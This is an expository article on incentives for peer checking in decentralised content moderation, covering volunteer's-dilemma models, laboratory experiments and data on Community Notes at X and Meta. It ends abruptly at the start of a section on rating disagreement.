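# Incentive design for peer monitoring: free riding and the cost of checking content in decentralised moderation

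## Decentralised moderation and the work of checking

Content moderation means deciding which posts on a website to leave alone, remove, label with a warning or show to fewer people. On most large social networks, the company does this itself with paid staff and software. In decentralised moderation, users look for posts that break the community's rules and judge them. The weakness of this arrangement is that examining a post takes time and effort, while everyone who visits the site benefits, including people who have never examined one. Game theorists and researchers of online communities have proposed many ways to reward the users who check posts, and have tried some of them in laboratories and on live platforms.

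A *violation* is a post that breaks the community's rules. A *check* is the work of examining a post, or a correction to it, to judge whether it breaks the rules or is true. A *checker*, which game theorists usually call a "monitor", is a user who does a check.

In *Decentralised content moderation*, Friedl and Morgan (2024) define the term as moderation in which many actors or institutions share both authority and responsibility. They treat decentralisation as a matter of degree. On Reddit, volunteer moderators write the rules for each message board, or subreddit, and carry out the vast majority of removals, but Reddit's employees can still suspend an account or delete a whole subreddit. Mastodon, a social network made up of independent servers, is more decentralised. Each server's administrators set their own rules, and no higher authority can overrule them. They can refuse to carry posts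 from another server but cannot shut it down. Ordinary users generally have no direct say in their server's rules.

### Four kinds of work

Someone first has to notice that a post looks wrong. A reader scrolling past can do this in a second and press a report button. Most of the effort goes into checking, which can mean opening the source, looking for the original photograph, and reading the rule that the post may have broken. Someone then has to write a correction, putting the finding into a few sentences that a stranger will understand and believe. Finally, someone has to judge the reports and corrections that other people have sent in. Doing this carefully means repeating part of the check, but a careless judge can click a verdict without doing so.

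Sites divide these jobs between users and staff in different ways. With reporting, users notice problems and the company judges them. YouTube, Facebook and TikTok all have "trusted flaggers", people or organisations whose reports get special attention. With voting, users also judge the content. Readers of the technology news site Slashdot score one another's comments up or down, and most readers don't see the low-scoring ones. Note-writing is the most work for users, because they have to research and write a text that others then judge. The best-known example is Community Notes, where users of X (formerly Twitter) add context to one another's posts.

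### Why sites hand the work to their users

Scale and cost are the most obvious reasons to decentralise moderation. When Kleppmann (2021) argued in *Decentralised content moderation* that users should make the decisions, Facebook had around 15,000 content moderators, very few relative to its number of users, and by all accounts the job was horrible. Kleppmann suggested that every user might instead moderate from time to time, as citizens serve on juries. He also noted that J. Nathan Matias questioned whether volunteers could cope at that scale, given that Facebook reportedly spent $500 million a year on moderation. That figure suggests both how much a company could save and how much work would fall to unpaid users. Friedl and Morgan suspect that companies sometimes decentralise moderation to cut such expenses and hand off difficult decisions.

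The other argument made to the public is about legitimacy. *Beyond Community Notes* (Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a review of systems like X's, reports that professional fact-checkers are slow and expensive, and that in the United States they have been accused of bias, particularly by the political right. Meta has replaced its American fact-checking programme with notes from users, arguing that it should not be an arbiter of truth. Kleppmann, whose political starting point is quite different, objects to letting a few chief executives set the limits of speech. Friedl and Morgan add the practical advantage that members of a community know its habits and care how it turns out.

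Some systems have no central owner to check content. Usenet, a system of discussion groups that independent servers have passed among themselves since 1980, had no general content policy and no body that could have enforced one. The creator of a group could appoint a moderator to approve every message before it went out, but this created a bottleneck, and most creators did not appoint one. The lack of moderation hardly mattered for years, because the early users were mostly academics who cared about their reputation with one another. Then the wider public arrived and spam flooded in, and server operators had only crude tools against it, such as banning users or refusing another server's traffic. Friedl and Morgan count this spam problem among the reasons for Usenet's decline.

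None of these reasons reduces the work. According to Friedl and Morgan, decentralised moderation takes a lot of time and resources and does not scale as easily as a central operation, and communities often have no money to pay for it.

### How a Community Note reaches the reader

Suppose someone posts a photograph of a flooded street on X with a caption saying it was taken yesterday. A contributor (a user who has joined the Community Notes programme) recognises the picture from a storm years ago, finds the original news story, and writes a short note with a link to it. At first only other contributors can see the note. They read it and rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.

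A note on X appears under a post only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The software works out who tends to disagree with whom from how contributors have rated earlier notes. If one political camp likes the note and the other rejects it, the note stays hidden, however large the first camp is. Programmers call this "bridging". The post stays online either way. According to X, its staff cannot edit a note, and a post's author who objects to one can ask for further review. The company also publishes the code and the data, which is why so much of the research on user-written corrections concerns X.

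Lloyd and colleagues estimate that about 90% of notes are never published, because they get too few ratings or too little agreement among raters. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the Washington think tank R Street Institute, analysed public data from September 2025 to March 2026. The data included 423,915 notes and about 35.5 million ratings, but the great majority of notes never received a verdict. Many had too few ratings. Others had dozens, mostly favourable, but from only one side of politics. An unpublished note may therefore be accurate.

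Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that propose notes. By the count of the online publication Indicator, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the system, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a single program of their own wrote 52% of the notes that went on display that June. Human contributors rate AI notes through the same process as human ones, so the volunteers' work on X has shifted from writing towards rating, and rating is now the scarcer labour. Miller and colleagues describe contributors' attention as finite. In their data, 54% of the undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, which is in effect the minimum for display.

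Other platforms have built close relatives of the system:

- **Meta.** The steps on Meta's *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, are much the same as on X. Any user can request a note, a contributor writes up to 500 characters with a link to a source, and the note appears once people who normally disagree rate it helpful. Meta publishes notes in the United States and is testing the system in sixteen Latin American countries.
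- **TikTok.** Its version, Footnotes, began as an American test that Presser (2025), in *Testing a new feature to enhance content on TikTok*, announced as the company's head of operations and trust and safety. It also looks for agreement between people with differing opinions, but TikTok kept its professional fact-checkers alongside it.
- **YouTube.** Users write the notes, while outside raters, whom the company pays, judge them.
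- **Weibo.** On the Chinese network, users find the doubtful posts, gather the evidence and write the corrections. As Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation*, describe the system, which has the name Weibo Annotations, the platform itself then reviews each correction and controls its display.

These platforms rely mostly on volunteers for the human part of the work. Lloyd and colleagues found that X, Meta, TikTok and YouTube each depend to some extent on unpaid labour, and that the usual reward, if any, is public reputation. Weibo is a partial exception because it has paid small sums for some approved corrections since May 2025.

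### Public goods, free riding and equilibrium

Checkers produce a site with fewer false and abusive posts. Economists would class this as a *public good*, something that benefits everyone whether or not they helped to provide it, such as street lighting. *Free riding* means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to provide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* sets out three conditions under which the temptation to free ride is strongest: what each person receives depends mainly on what the others do, a person gives up more by contributing than they gain from that one contribution, and one person's choice has little effect on anyone else's.

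For example, a small forum might have ten members and one new post each day. Any member can check the post, which takes time and attention that we can value at 3 units. If at least one member checks it, any violation is removed. Averaged over days with and without a violation, this is worth 1 unit to each of the ten members. If nobody checks, nobody benefits. One check therefore uses 3 units and produces 10, a net gain of 7 for the forum as a whole.

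If nobody else is going to check today's post, one member, Ana, gains 1 from checking it at a cost of 3, so she ends up 2 worse off. If somebody else is already checking it, she gets her 1 regardless, and a second check would only cost her 3. Either way, she does better not to check. The other nine members can reason the same way, so the post goes unchecked and everyone ends the day with zero.

Game theorists call such a result a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by departing alone. A Nash equilibrium need not be a good outcome. If the ten members took turns, each would give up 3 once every ten days and gain 10, which is far better than zero for all of them. But the rota is not an equilibrium in this simple game, because when Ana's turn comes she can skip it, save 3 and lose only 1. She might keep to the rota if she expected the others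 to notice and respond, but for that they need a way of noticing.

If the posts are scams and a check is worth 5 to each member instead of 1, Ana gains 2 by checking when nobody else will. One member checking while nine do nothing is then a Nash equilibrium, because the checker would lose by stopping and any of the nine would lose 3 by making a second check that adds nothing. There are ten such equilibria, one for each possible checker, and every member would prefer one in which somebody else checks. This is free riding in the strict sense. When nobody checked, the forum had a free-rider problem but no free riders, because there was no checking to benefit from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same distinction, which matters for a moderator because an empty report queue and a queue that three exhausted volunteers clear every night call for different remedies.

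Community Notes looks more like the scam version. Indicator reported that in 2024 between 30,000 and 40,000 people a month wrote at least one note, and the top 1% of contributors wrote almost a third of the notes rated helpful. This fits free riding but does not prove it, because many people may not take part simply because they have never heard of the programme or doubt that they know enough.

Many of the formal results about checking use a looser idea, the *ε-Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain more than a small number ε (epsilon) by changing strategy alone. In the earlier forum example, a check is worth 1 to each member. If better tools lower the cost of a check from 3 to 1.1 and Ana does all the checking, she could gain only 0.1 a day by stopping, since she would save 1.1 and lose 1. Nobody else would gain by joining in. The arrangement is therefore not a Nash equilibrium,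 but it is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε equal to 0.1. It may well last in practice, because people seldom change a habit for so little.

*Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) uses the running example of a forum that forbids content such as copyrighted images and defamatory comments. Members want to post, and each check takes the checker a little effort. Even though the model rewards members for catching violations, in one of its equilibria nobody volunteers to check, every post goes up unchecked, and no member has a reason to behave differently. The reward makes a better equilibrium possible but doesn't guarantee that the community will reach it.

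Rewards also create a problem when a checker finds nothing wrong. In the model of Alechina and colleagues, a checker who finds a violation can show it to everyone, and confirming it takes no time, but a checker who reports that a post is fine has nothing to show. They point out that a self-interested checker who expects no violations will skip the work and report none. A contributor on X can likewise tap "helpful" without opening the link. And for much of what people post, as Kleppmann stresses, no clear line separates satire from misinformation, or disagreement from harassment, so there may be no fixed truth against which to judge even an honest verdict. Any scheme for getting users to moderate one another therefore needs a way to decide who will do the checking and to tell whether they did it properly.

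## Why a user may leave the checking to others

The ten-member forum is one case of a more general game in which a site has *n* users. Each new post is a violation with probability *b*, and removing a violation is worth *v* to every user. One check is enough to settle whether a post breaks the rules, and it costs the checker *c*. Nobody knows beforehand which posts are violations, so checking a post has an expected benefit of *bv* to the checker and *nbv* to all users together.

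Users as a group should want a check whenever *nbv* is greater than *c*, but a user acting alone will do one only if *bv* is greater than *c*. Suppose a site has 1,000 users (*n* = 1,000), one post in twenty is a violation (*b* = 0.05), removing a violation is worth 4 units to each user (*v* = 4), and *c* is 0.3. A check then brings the users 200 units in total, but nobody does one because the checker would receive only 0.2, which is less than *c*. Adding more users raises the total benefit but not the checker's own.

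Users leave posts unchecked in large part because violations are rare. The same user would spend 0.3 to remove a post they knew was a scam, since its removal is worth 4 to them, but won't spend it on a post that is probably fine.

### Waiting for somebody else

When *c* is smaller than *bv*, a user who knew that nobody else would check the post would check it, but every user would prefer that somebody else did. Diekmann (1985) analysed this game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* and connected it with the psychologists Darley and Latané's idea of diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each bystander to do less when others could act.

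Strangers on a large site cannot easily agree on whose turn it is to check, so it makes sense to look for an equilibrium in which they all behave alike. It can't be one in which everyone always checks or everyone always abstains, because in either case each user would do better to switch. Each user therefore abstains with some probability *q* and checks otherwise, which game theorists call a mixed strategy.

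A user will leave a decision to chance only if both options pay the same. Checking pays *bv* − *c*. Abstaining pays *bv* if at least one of the other *n* − 1 users checks, which happens with probability 1 − *q*^(*n*−1). Setting the two equal gives

*bv* − *c* = *bv* × (1 − *q*^(*n*−1))

and, after cancelling *bv* on both sides,

*q*^(*n*−1) = *c*/*bv*, so *q* = (*c*/*bv*)^(1/(*n*−1)).

The post goes unchecked when all *n* users abstain, which has probability

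*q*^*n* = (*c*/*bv*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

Now keep *b* at 0.05 and *v* at 4, but let a check cost only 0.04. The ratio *c*/*bv* is then 0.2.

| Users | Chance that a given user checks | Expected number of checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 1.6 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 1.6 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.0016 | 1.6 | 0.20 |

As the site grows from two users to 1,000, the expected number of checks barely changes, but the probability that nobody checks rises fivefold. The first half of the derivation shows that a user is willing to choose at random whether to check only if the probability that all the others abstain is exactly 0.2, whatever the size of the site. The post goes unchecked if the others abstain and this user does too. With two users, this user abstains with probability 0.2, so the post goes unchecked with probability 0.04. With 1,000 users,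 this user almost certainly abstains, so the probability is almost exactly 0.2.

Each user's expected gain is *bv* − *c*, or 0.16, however many users there are. Diekmann likewise noted that the mixed strategy earns a player no more than volunteering would. The total expected gain for 1,000 users is 160 units. A single reliable check would take 0.04 units of work and produce a net gain of 199.96 units, about 40 more. One post in a hundred is also a violation that nobody catches.

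Users check fewer posts as violations become rarer. If the share of violations falls from 5% to 2%, *c*/*bv* rises to 0.5 and about half of all posts go unchecked. At 1%, a check is worth no more than it costs, so users stop checking.

### The user who always checks

The game also has *n* unequal equilibria, in each of which exactly one player volunteers (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018, *Yes, I'll do it*). If everyone knows that Ana reads every post, nobody else has a reason to, and Ana has a reason to continue because she knows the others rely on her. Each post is then checked exactly once. But the others must know about Ana and notice if she stops, which is easier in a forum of forty people than on a platform of millions.

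The game doesn't determine which user does the checking. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* answers this question for the case where people can choose how much effort to make. It considers programmers and system administrators whose joint effort determines a computer system's reliability, which it treats as a public good. Each person wants total effort to rise until one more unit would cost them as much as it is worth to them. The person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost wants the largest total and supplies all of it. Everyone else already has more reliability than they would have worked for, so they supply nothing.

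Varian adds that the user who cares most may be the wrong person to do the checking, because the group does best when the work goes to whoever can do it with the least effort. On a medical forum, a worried patient may spend an hour looking up a claim about a drug that a pharmacist reading the same thread could have checked in a minute.

In Varian's model, the total effort of identical people stays the same as the group grows, while the amount that would be best for them keeps rising. When some people find the work easier than others, a larger group does better because it is more likely to include someone who finds it easy. This holds for tasks where efforts add up or where the best single effort decides the outcome, as when one good check settles a post. Hirshleifer (1983) had already distinguished these from "weakest-link" tasks, where the worst effort decides the outcome. For example, if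 every member of a private group can admit newcomers, one careless member is enough to let spammers in, so the risk rises with the number of members.

To prevent free riding where efforts add up, Varian proposes a fine for system failures. The person who could have prevented the failure most easily pays an amount equal to everyone else's loss. This is hard to apply to a website because, as Alechina and colleagues observe, users of an open system can leave and come back under another name.

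On a real site, each user also knows only their own costs. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2020), in *Volunteering at the Workplace under Incomplete Information*, build on earlier work by Weesie to show that there is then an equilibrium in which users whose ratio of cost to benefit is below a cut-off always volunteer and the rest never do. The cut-off falls as the expected size of the group rises. An outsider who sees a few people doing everything might attribute it to their character, although each of them is only comparing a cost with a benefit.

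### Volunteers in the laboratory

The prediction that larger groups fail more often has little experimental support. Kopányi-Peuker ran the volunteer's dilemma once with 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia. If anyone in a group volunteered, every member received 10 euros, and each volunteer paid 5 euros in some groups and 8 in others. At the lower cost, 31% volunteered in groups of three, 20% in groups of fifteen and 21% in a single group of 103, while the mixed equilibrium predicts about 30%, 5% and less than 1%.

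Groups of three had at least one volunteer 67% of the time at the lower cost and 41% at the higher. Every group of fifteen or more had one. Each cost was tested with only one group of 39 and one of about a hundred, but when a fifth of the members volunteer, a group that large is almost certain to include a volunteer. Large groups waste effort instead, because more people volunteer than are needed. In the group of 103, around twenty people each paid 5 euros for something that one of them could have provided.

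*An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) also varied group size, and its subjects played repeatedly. People volunteered less in larger groups, as the formula predicts, but groups without any volunteer became rarer, which contradicts it. Both results can be reproduced by adding "noise" to the equilibrium, so that people tend to choose the better-paying option but don't always do so. A large group then needs only one member to volunteer by mistake.

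In both experiments everyone decided at once. Readers of a website can wait to see whether somebody else acts, and a false post does much of its harm while they wait. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment in which Babcock and colleagues gave three-person groups two minutes to find a volunteer. About 84% of the groups succeeded, but in roughly two thirds of those cases the volunteer came forward only at the last moment.

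### Claiming to have checked

All this assumes that a volunteer who offers to check a post actually checks it, but other users usually see only the verdict. Suppose the site pays a reward *r* for each submitted verdict, and nobody else is looking at the post. A user who does the work gets *r* + *bv* − *c*, and one who clicks "no violation" without reading gets *r*. The difference is *bv* − *c*, the same as without the reward, so the reward increases the number of verdicts without increasing checking.

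A false verdict can also be worse than none, because a post wrongly marked as fine no longer looks as if it needs checking, so the next reader moves on.

One way around this is to pay checkers only for the violations they find, since they can prove those. With a reward *R* for each find, a check is worth *b*(*v* + *R*) − *c*. In the earlier example, where a check cost 0.3 and nobody checked, *R* must exceed 2 to make checking worthwhile. If violations fall from 5% of posts to 1%, *R* must exceed 26. Alechina and colleagues' token scheme pays for finds, and they prove that such a scheme can never stop deliberate violations completely. If checkers caught every violation, nobody would post any, so the checkers would stop reading and breaking the rules would become worthwhile again.

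### Who pays for the enforcement

Communities often punish free riders, but somebody has to notice the offence and carry out the punishment. Enforcing a norm is therefore a public good too, and the temptation to leave it to others is called the *second-order free-rider problem*. Checking posts is already second-order work, because it protects the original public good, which is that people keep to the rules. Punishing lazy checkers would require somebody to watch them, somebody else to check that this was done, and so on.

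DeAngelo and Gee (2018), in *Peers or Police?*, tested whether people will pay to watch one another. Their 272 students played ten rounds in fixed groups of four. Each round had three steps:

1. Each student divided five tokens between a private account, which paid the owner $2 a token, and a public account, which paid $1 a token to all four members.
2. The students could find out what others had given. In some groups this happened automatically. In others, each student chose whether to spend $1 on it.
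3. They could punish anyone they had caught, paying $1 for every $3 that the offender lost.

Looking was imperfect. It revealed someone who had held tokens back only two times in three, while those who gave everything always showed up.

A purely selfish player would never pay to look. In the last round punishing brings no benefit, so there is no point in finding out whom to punish and no reason to contribute. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But students who could pay to look at one particular neighbour did so 26% of the time, which is well above zero and far below the rate assumed in the automatic version. Each neighbour had only one possible watcher, so nobody could hope that someone else would look instead. In the other 74% of cases, the student was in the position of a user for whom *c* is greater than *bv*.

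That quarter was enough to keep contributions up. Students gave about 2.7 tokens out of five, much the same as when checking was automatic, although they caught fewer than one person per group on average, compared with about 2.5. The people they caught paid penalties roughly twice as heavy.

Collective monitoring failed when all four group members had to pledge $1 before a shared monitor would report on everybody, with the money returned if anyone refused. About a third of students pledged, so groups set up the monitor only once in 160 chances, and contributions were 35% lower than when neighbours watched each other. The journal version, *Peers or police?* (2020), reports a 44% drop in contributions when groups had to set up the monitor themselves. The students who gave least to the public account were also the least willing to pay for a monitor that might expose them. Spammers could similarly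 vote against paying for a moderator if a forum left that decision to its members.

Requiring all four pledges lets one person block the rest, but relaxing the rule may reduce pledging. In pilot sessions run by DeAngelo and Gee, the share who pledged fell from 27% to 14% when three pledges out of four were enough. The sessions had only about 25 students each, and the difference was not significant at the usual level. Still, it is in the direction the second-order problem predicts, since a member can keep the dollar and hope the other three will pay.

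People do sometimes pay for someone else to enforce the rules. In *Gun For Hire*, Andreoni and Gee (2011) offered groups a cheap delegated enforcer whose rules make full compliance the only equilibrium. Subjects paid to hire it more than 70% of the time, and it raised their welfare by 15% to 40%. By contrast, the monitor in *Peers or Police?* cost each member a dollar, and members still had to pay for any punishment themselves.

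### Paying to check a post

*Moderating (Mis)information*, by Meyer, Mukherjee and Rentschler, reports the closest laboratory model of content moderation. The experiment put 180 students into groups of five to vote on whether a hidden jar was brown or purple. If the group voted correctly, every member earned 50 experimental francs. Each member also had a private stake of up to 100 francs in one colour, unrelated to the jar's actual colour, so some had good reason to mislead the others.

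Before voting, members could buy a clue about the jar and post about it on a small simulated social network. They could lie about what the clue said and how much information they had bought. Meyer and colleagues compared three ways of checking posts: members could pay 5 francs to check any post they saw, each post had a 20% chance of being checked by the computer, or both methods were used. The results appeared beside the post for everyone who could see it, so one member's payment informed the others too.

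In a companion experiment, 41% of posts contained misinformation when there were no checks. Every form of checking reduced that share, and combining members' checks with the computer's random checks cut it by 22 percentage points, more than half. Only checks by members led to better votes than no moderation. With them, groups chose the right colour about as often as groups in which lying was impossible, and they were better off even after paying for the checks. The overall rate of checking was similar in each version, so members' checks probably worked better because members picked the posts that mattered to them, while the computer picked at random.

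In half the sessions, the penalty for lying was harsher. After catching a member lying, the computer automatically checked that member for the next two rounds. The share of false posts was no lower in these sessions. The journal version, *Moderating (mis)information*, adds that fewer members posted at all under this rule.

The students did not free ride so much that the site filled with lies again, but the conditions favoured checking. Leaving aside the private stakes, a 5-franc check pays for itself if it raises the chance of a correct vote by ten percentage points, and in a group of five each student has few others to rely on. More importantly, the students bought their verdicts from a computer that always gave the right answer, so they had no source to read and could neither make a mistake nor fake the work. The experiment therefore supports peer checking where checks are cheap and cannot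 be faked, but it does not test what happens when effort is hidden. Meyer and colleagues recommend repeating it with a higher price. They also cite a 2017 study by Jun, Meng and Johar, which found that people were less likely to fact-check a statement when they thought others might do it.

### Duty, anger and enjoyment

An obvious reply to the whole model is that people check posts for reasons that have nothing to do with *bv*. Some think it their duty, some are angry at spammers, and some enjoy tracking down the source of a photograph. Let such a motive be worth *u* to the person who does the check and nothing to anybody else. It works as a discount on the cost, so *c* − *u* replaces *c* throughout:

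chance that nobody checks = ((*c* − *u*)/*bv*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

In the example with 1,000 users and a check costing 0.04, a sense of duty worth 0.03 cuts the chance that nobody checks from 20% to 5%. If the value of that sense of duty, *u*, exceeds the cost of a check, *c*, the user will check whatever the others do, so the formula no longer applies.

A few users who check out of duty can reverse the effect of size. If 1% of users do so and the rest never check, a post seen by ten users goes unchecked 90% of the time, while a post seen by 1,000 is almost always checked. But this calculation covers only one post. A site with a hundred times as many users also has roughly a hundred times as many posts, so each dutiful user has as many to check as before.

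In *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) tested these motives on a job very close to moderation. More than 2,000 workers on a German online labour market rated forum comments about migration, partly on whether they contained hate speech. They could then volunteer to rate thirty more comments. If anyone on a team volunteered, every member got a bonus of 0.90 euros. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members, and about 93% could later recall their team's size.

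When the researchers told another set of workers that the extra ratings would serve no purpose beyond the bonus, team size began to matter, as the theory predicts. The 2020 draft of the study, which used an earlier sample, gives a rough estimate of the private motive. Among workers whose pay did not depend on others, 68% took on a second batch of comments about refugees for 0.90 euros, and 27% did so for nothing. The work typically lasted eight to sixteen minutes.

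Each worker made this choice once, so none of these experiments shows how long a sense of duty lasts in a volunteer who makes it every day on a real platform.

Some private motives also encourage the wrong behaviour. Hillenbrand and colleagues found that workers who expected others to volunteer were more likely to volunteer themselves, and suggest that they did not want to look selfish. Someone who wants to look helpful can mostly do so by clicking a verdict without checking the post, so this motive, like the reward *r*, does little to solve the problem of hidden effort. Anger and enjoyment affect which posts people choose. Meyer and colleagues expected their most partisan subjects to check the posts that contradicted their own side. People who check for fun will tend to pick posts that are quick to expose, so hard ones can go unchecked even on a site with many volunteers.

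## What a check costs and which posts go unchecked

The R Street Institute assumes that a volunteer on X spends a minute and a half rating a Community Note, and that researching a note takes between twenty minutes and two hours. At a minute and a half each, the ratings on notes from September 2025 to March 2026 took about 840,000 hours, or roughly 700 full-time jobs over those months.

These are guesses at an average, and the effort of checking varies a great deal from post to post. Most people can see that a post promising free cryptocurrency is a scam, but a rater judging a post that misreads a real medical study has to read the study. Notes on both posts are in the same queue, and volunteers choose which to rate.

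In *The Laziness of the Crowd*, Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) tested whether volunteers avoid posts that are hard to check. They searched the public Community Notes archive for vaccine posts from January 2024 to June 2025 that a contributor had called misleading in a proposed note. They dropped posts that had since disappeared and posts that made no claim about vaccine safety, which left 2,250.

They then recruited 382 Americans through Prolific, a website that supplies paid survey participants, and showed each fifteen posts without the notes. Two people scored each post from 1 to 5 on how believable it was and how difficult it would be to fact-check.

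### Hard claims get fewer ratings

Only 6.9% of the posts had a note on display. The rate was 9.3% for posts a judge found very easy to check and 5.0% for those the judge found very difficult.

Contributors proposed about as many notes on the hard posts as on the easy ones, but those notes drew fewer ratings. The most favourably received note on a post had 69 ratings on average, with about 6.5 fewer for each step up the difficulty scale. The gap between the easiest and hardest claims was about 25 ratings. This comparison controls for the post's likes and reposts and its author's follower count, so the gap isn't simply due to hard claims reaching fewer people.

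Most of the missing ratings were favourable. Notes on hard claims also collected slightly fewer "not helpful" ratings, when they should have collected more if hard claims had mainly provoked more argument.

The judges also found the hard posts more believable. Difficulty and believability each went with a lower chance of a note appearing:

| Share of posts with a note on display | Very easy to check | Moderately to very difficult to check |
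|---|---|---|
| Not at all believable | 9.4% | 5.9% |
| Moderately to very believable | 8.3% | 4.6% |

Believable claims that are hard to check had the lowest rate and were also the largest group, with more than a quarter of all the judgements. These are the false claims most likely to deceive readers.

The volunteer's dilemma predicts something similar. In the earlier example of a site with 1,000 users, doubling the cost of a check from 0.04 to 0.08 cuts the expected number of checks per post from 1.6 to 0.9 and raises the share of posts left unchecked from 20% to 40%. A believable falsehood does more harm than an absurd one, so everybody should benefit more from correcting it. That added benefit should offset some of the extra work of checking it, but in the vaccine data it did not offset enough.

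Wack and colleagues considered two alternative explanations. One is that hard claims attract worse notes. Notes on hard claims had slightly fewer links (3.5 on average against 4.0) and were a word or two shorter, but these differences look too small to account for a gap of 25 ratings. Raters complained a little more often that these notes missed key points, but were no more likely to call them incorrect, biased or badly sourced.

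The other explanation is that the hard claims are true, in which case raters are right to leave the notes alone. To test this, the researchers ran every post through OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with web search and passed doubtful cases to GPT-5. The models judged 72% of the posts false and 17% true. They rated 21% of the hard posts and 18% of the easy posts as true, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were also less confident about the hard posts, so the test is weakest where it matters most.

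### What the vaccine study leaves open

The difficulty scores are the study's weak point. Two people who scored the same post barely agreed, and only about 7.5% of the variation in scores came from differences between posts. The rest came from differences between judges and from noise. Wack and colleagues argue that random noise in a measure tends to hide an effect, and averaging the two scores for each post did strengthen the main result. But when they compared only posts scored by the same person, the drop in total ratings was about as large as before and fell just short of the usual level of statistical significance.

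The judges were also not contributors, and they scored each post after a brief look, without trying to check it. That may matter less than it seems, because a volunteer deciding which note to rate also has only a superficial view of the claim.

More seriously, the sample includes only posts on which somebody had already proposed a note, so it leaves out any hard claim that every contributor skipped. The finding that writers treat hard and easy claims alike therefore applies only to claims that at least one writer took up, and writers may still avoid hard ones.

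The study also cannot separate free riding from a dislike of effort. Someone who skips a difficult note may expect that somebody else will probably rate it, or may find it so tiring that they would skip it even if there were no other raters. Telling these apart would require varying the number of other raters, which the archive doesn't allow. Wack and colleagues do think that the temptation to free ride is strong, because one experienced rater is almost a perfect substitute for another. They add that unofficial leaderboards celebrate successful note writers, but none exists for raters.

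The temptation to leave checking to others is probably stronger under the rules of Community Notes than in the volunteer's dilemma, where one check is enough. A note needs about ten ratings before it can be displayed, and a rater who spends twenty minutes reading a medical study will change the outcome only if the note is close to the threshold for display.

### Why people hesitate to report

Reporting a post takes less work than rating a note, but it still takes some effort. In *Cleaning Up the Streets*, Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023) interviewed 25 people who had recently flagged something on social media. To flag a post, a user has to go through several screens and decide which of the platform's categories of misconduct it falls under. Interviewees had reservations about this mental effort, and they raised privacy concerns when discussing possible changes to reporting.

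They also had little idea what happened to a report after they sent it. YouTube thanks the user in a pop-up but doesn't tell them the outcome. Facebook usually promises to tell the user when it has decided, and keeps a page where people can look up their past reports. Someone who never learns whether a report led to a removal has good reason to think reporting does almost no good, and then even a small effort is too much.

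The people interviewed kept reporting anyway. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a belief in general reciprocity, meaning that people flag posts because they expect others to do the same and think the combined effort keeps the site clean. This kind of private motive reduces the burden of checking, but it depends on what people believe about one another, so a user who came to think others weren't reporting might stop too.

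All 25 participants had flagged posts, and most belonged to marginalised groups, whose members are more likely to face online abuse. They described what makes reporting tiresome, but their accounts are much less useful for understanding the majority who don't report. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which users held platforms or moderators, rather than themselves, responsible for finding bad posts.

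Making reports easier also makes false reports easier. Players of online games have reported teammates they blamed for losing, and on Weibo, fans of Chinese celebrities have organised mass reports of posts that criticised their idols. Each false report takes a second to send, but a reviewer then has to examine it.

### What goes uncorrected on Meta's platforms

In September 2026 Meta announced that its American Community Notes programme had more than 1.4 million contributors and had published more than 50,000 notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in about a year and a half. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, points out that this is one note for every 28 people who signed up.

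According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), Meta has reported publishing only 6% of the notes that its users propose. If that rate held throughout, contributors wrote about 830,000 notes, fewer than one for each of the 1.4 million people who signed up. Signing up takes almost no effort, so the number of sign-ups measures goodwill better than work. Meta doesn't count a contributor's ratings until that person has submitted ten.

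In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, the journalist Mantzarlis (2026) examined how many posts that professionals had already found to be false carried a note. Of the Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025, only 3.0% did, compared with 20.5% on X. The Instagram posts without a note included one that misled parents about a childhood vaccine, one that promoted nicotine pouches as a remedy, and one that alleged cheating in New York's mayoral election.

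Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day with notes as it did under its American fact-checking programme, and that its system is much younger than X's. Both sides may be right, because fact-checkers choose claims they think are important, while contributors choose whatever catches their attention. A larger number of notes can therefore still miss almost everything AFP thought worth checking. The 3.0% measures the overlap between the two choices, not the share of all false posts on Instagram that get a note, which nobody could work out without first finding them all.

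Mündges reports a much larger gap. Meta put fact-checking labels on about 49 million pieces of content in the European Union in 2025, compared with 50,000 notes in the United States. Most of this gap probably has nothing to do with anyone's willingness to work, because after a fact-checker debunks a claim, Meta's software finds copies of it and labels them too, so a single check can cover thousands of posts. The two figures also measure different things, labelled posts in the European Union and notes in the United States.

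Mündges writes that every copy of a post has to go through the whole notes process again. But under Meta's rules, updated two weeks before Mündges's article appeared, raters can say whether a note also belongs on nearly identical posts, and if enough of them agree, Meta adds it there. How much this helps depends on how often raters answer that question. Still, copying a verdict is the only method here that reduces the checking effort per post without asking anyone to work harder.

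### Too few ratings or too little agreement

Free riding can explain why a note has too few ratings, but not why it stays hidden after dozens of people have rated it and split along political lines. An article in the Columbia Journalism Review, which examined almost two million notes from X, emphasises disagreement, while others blame a lack of raters.

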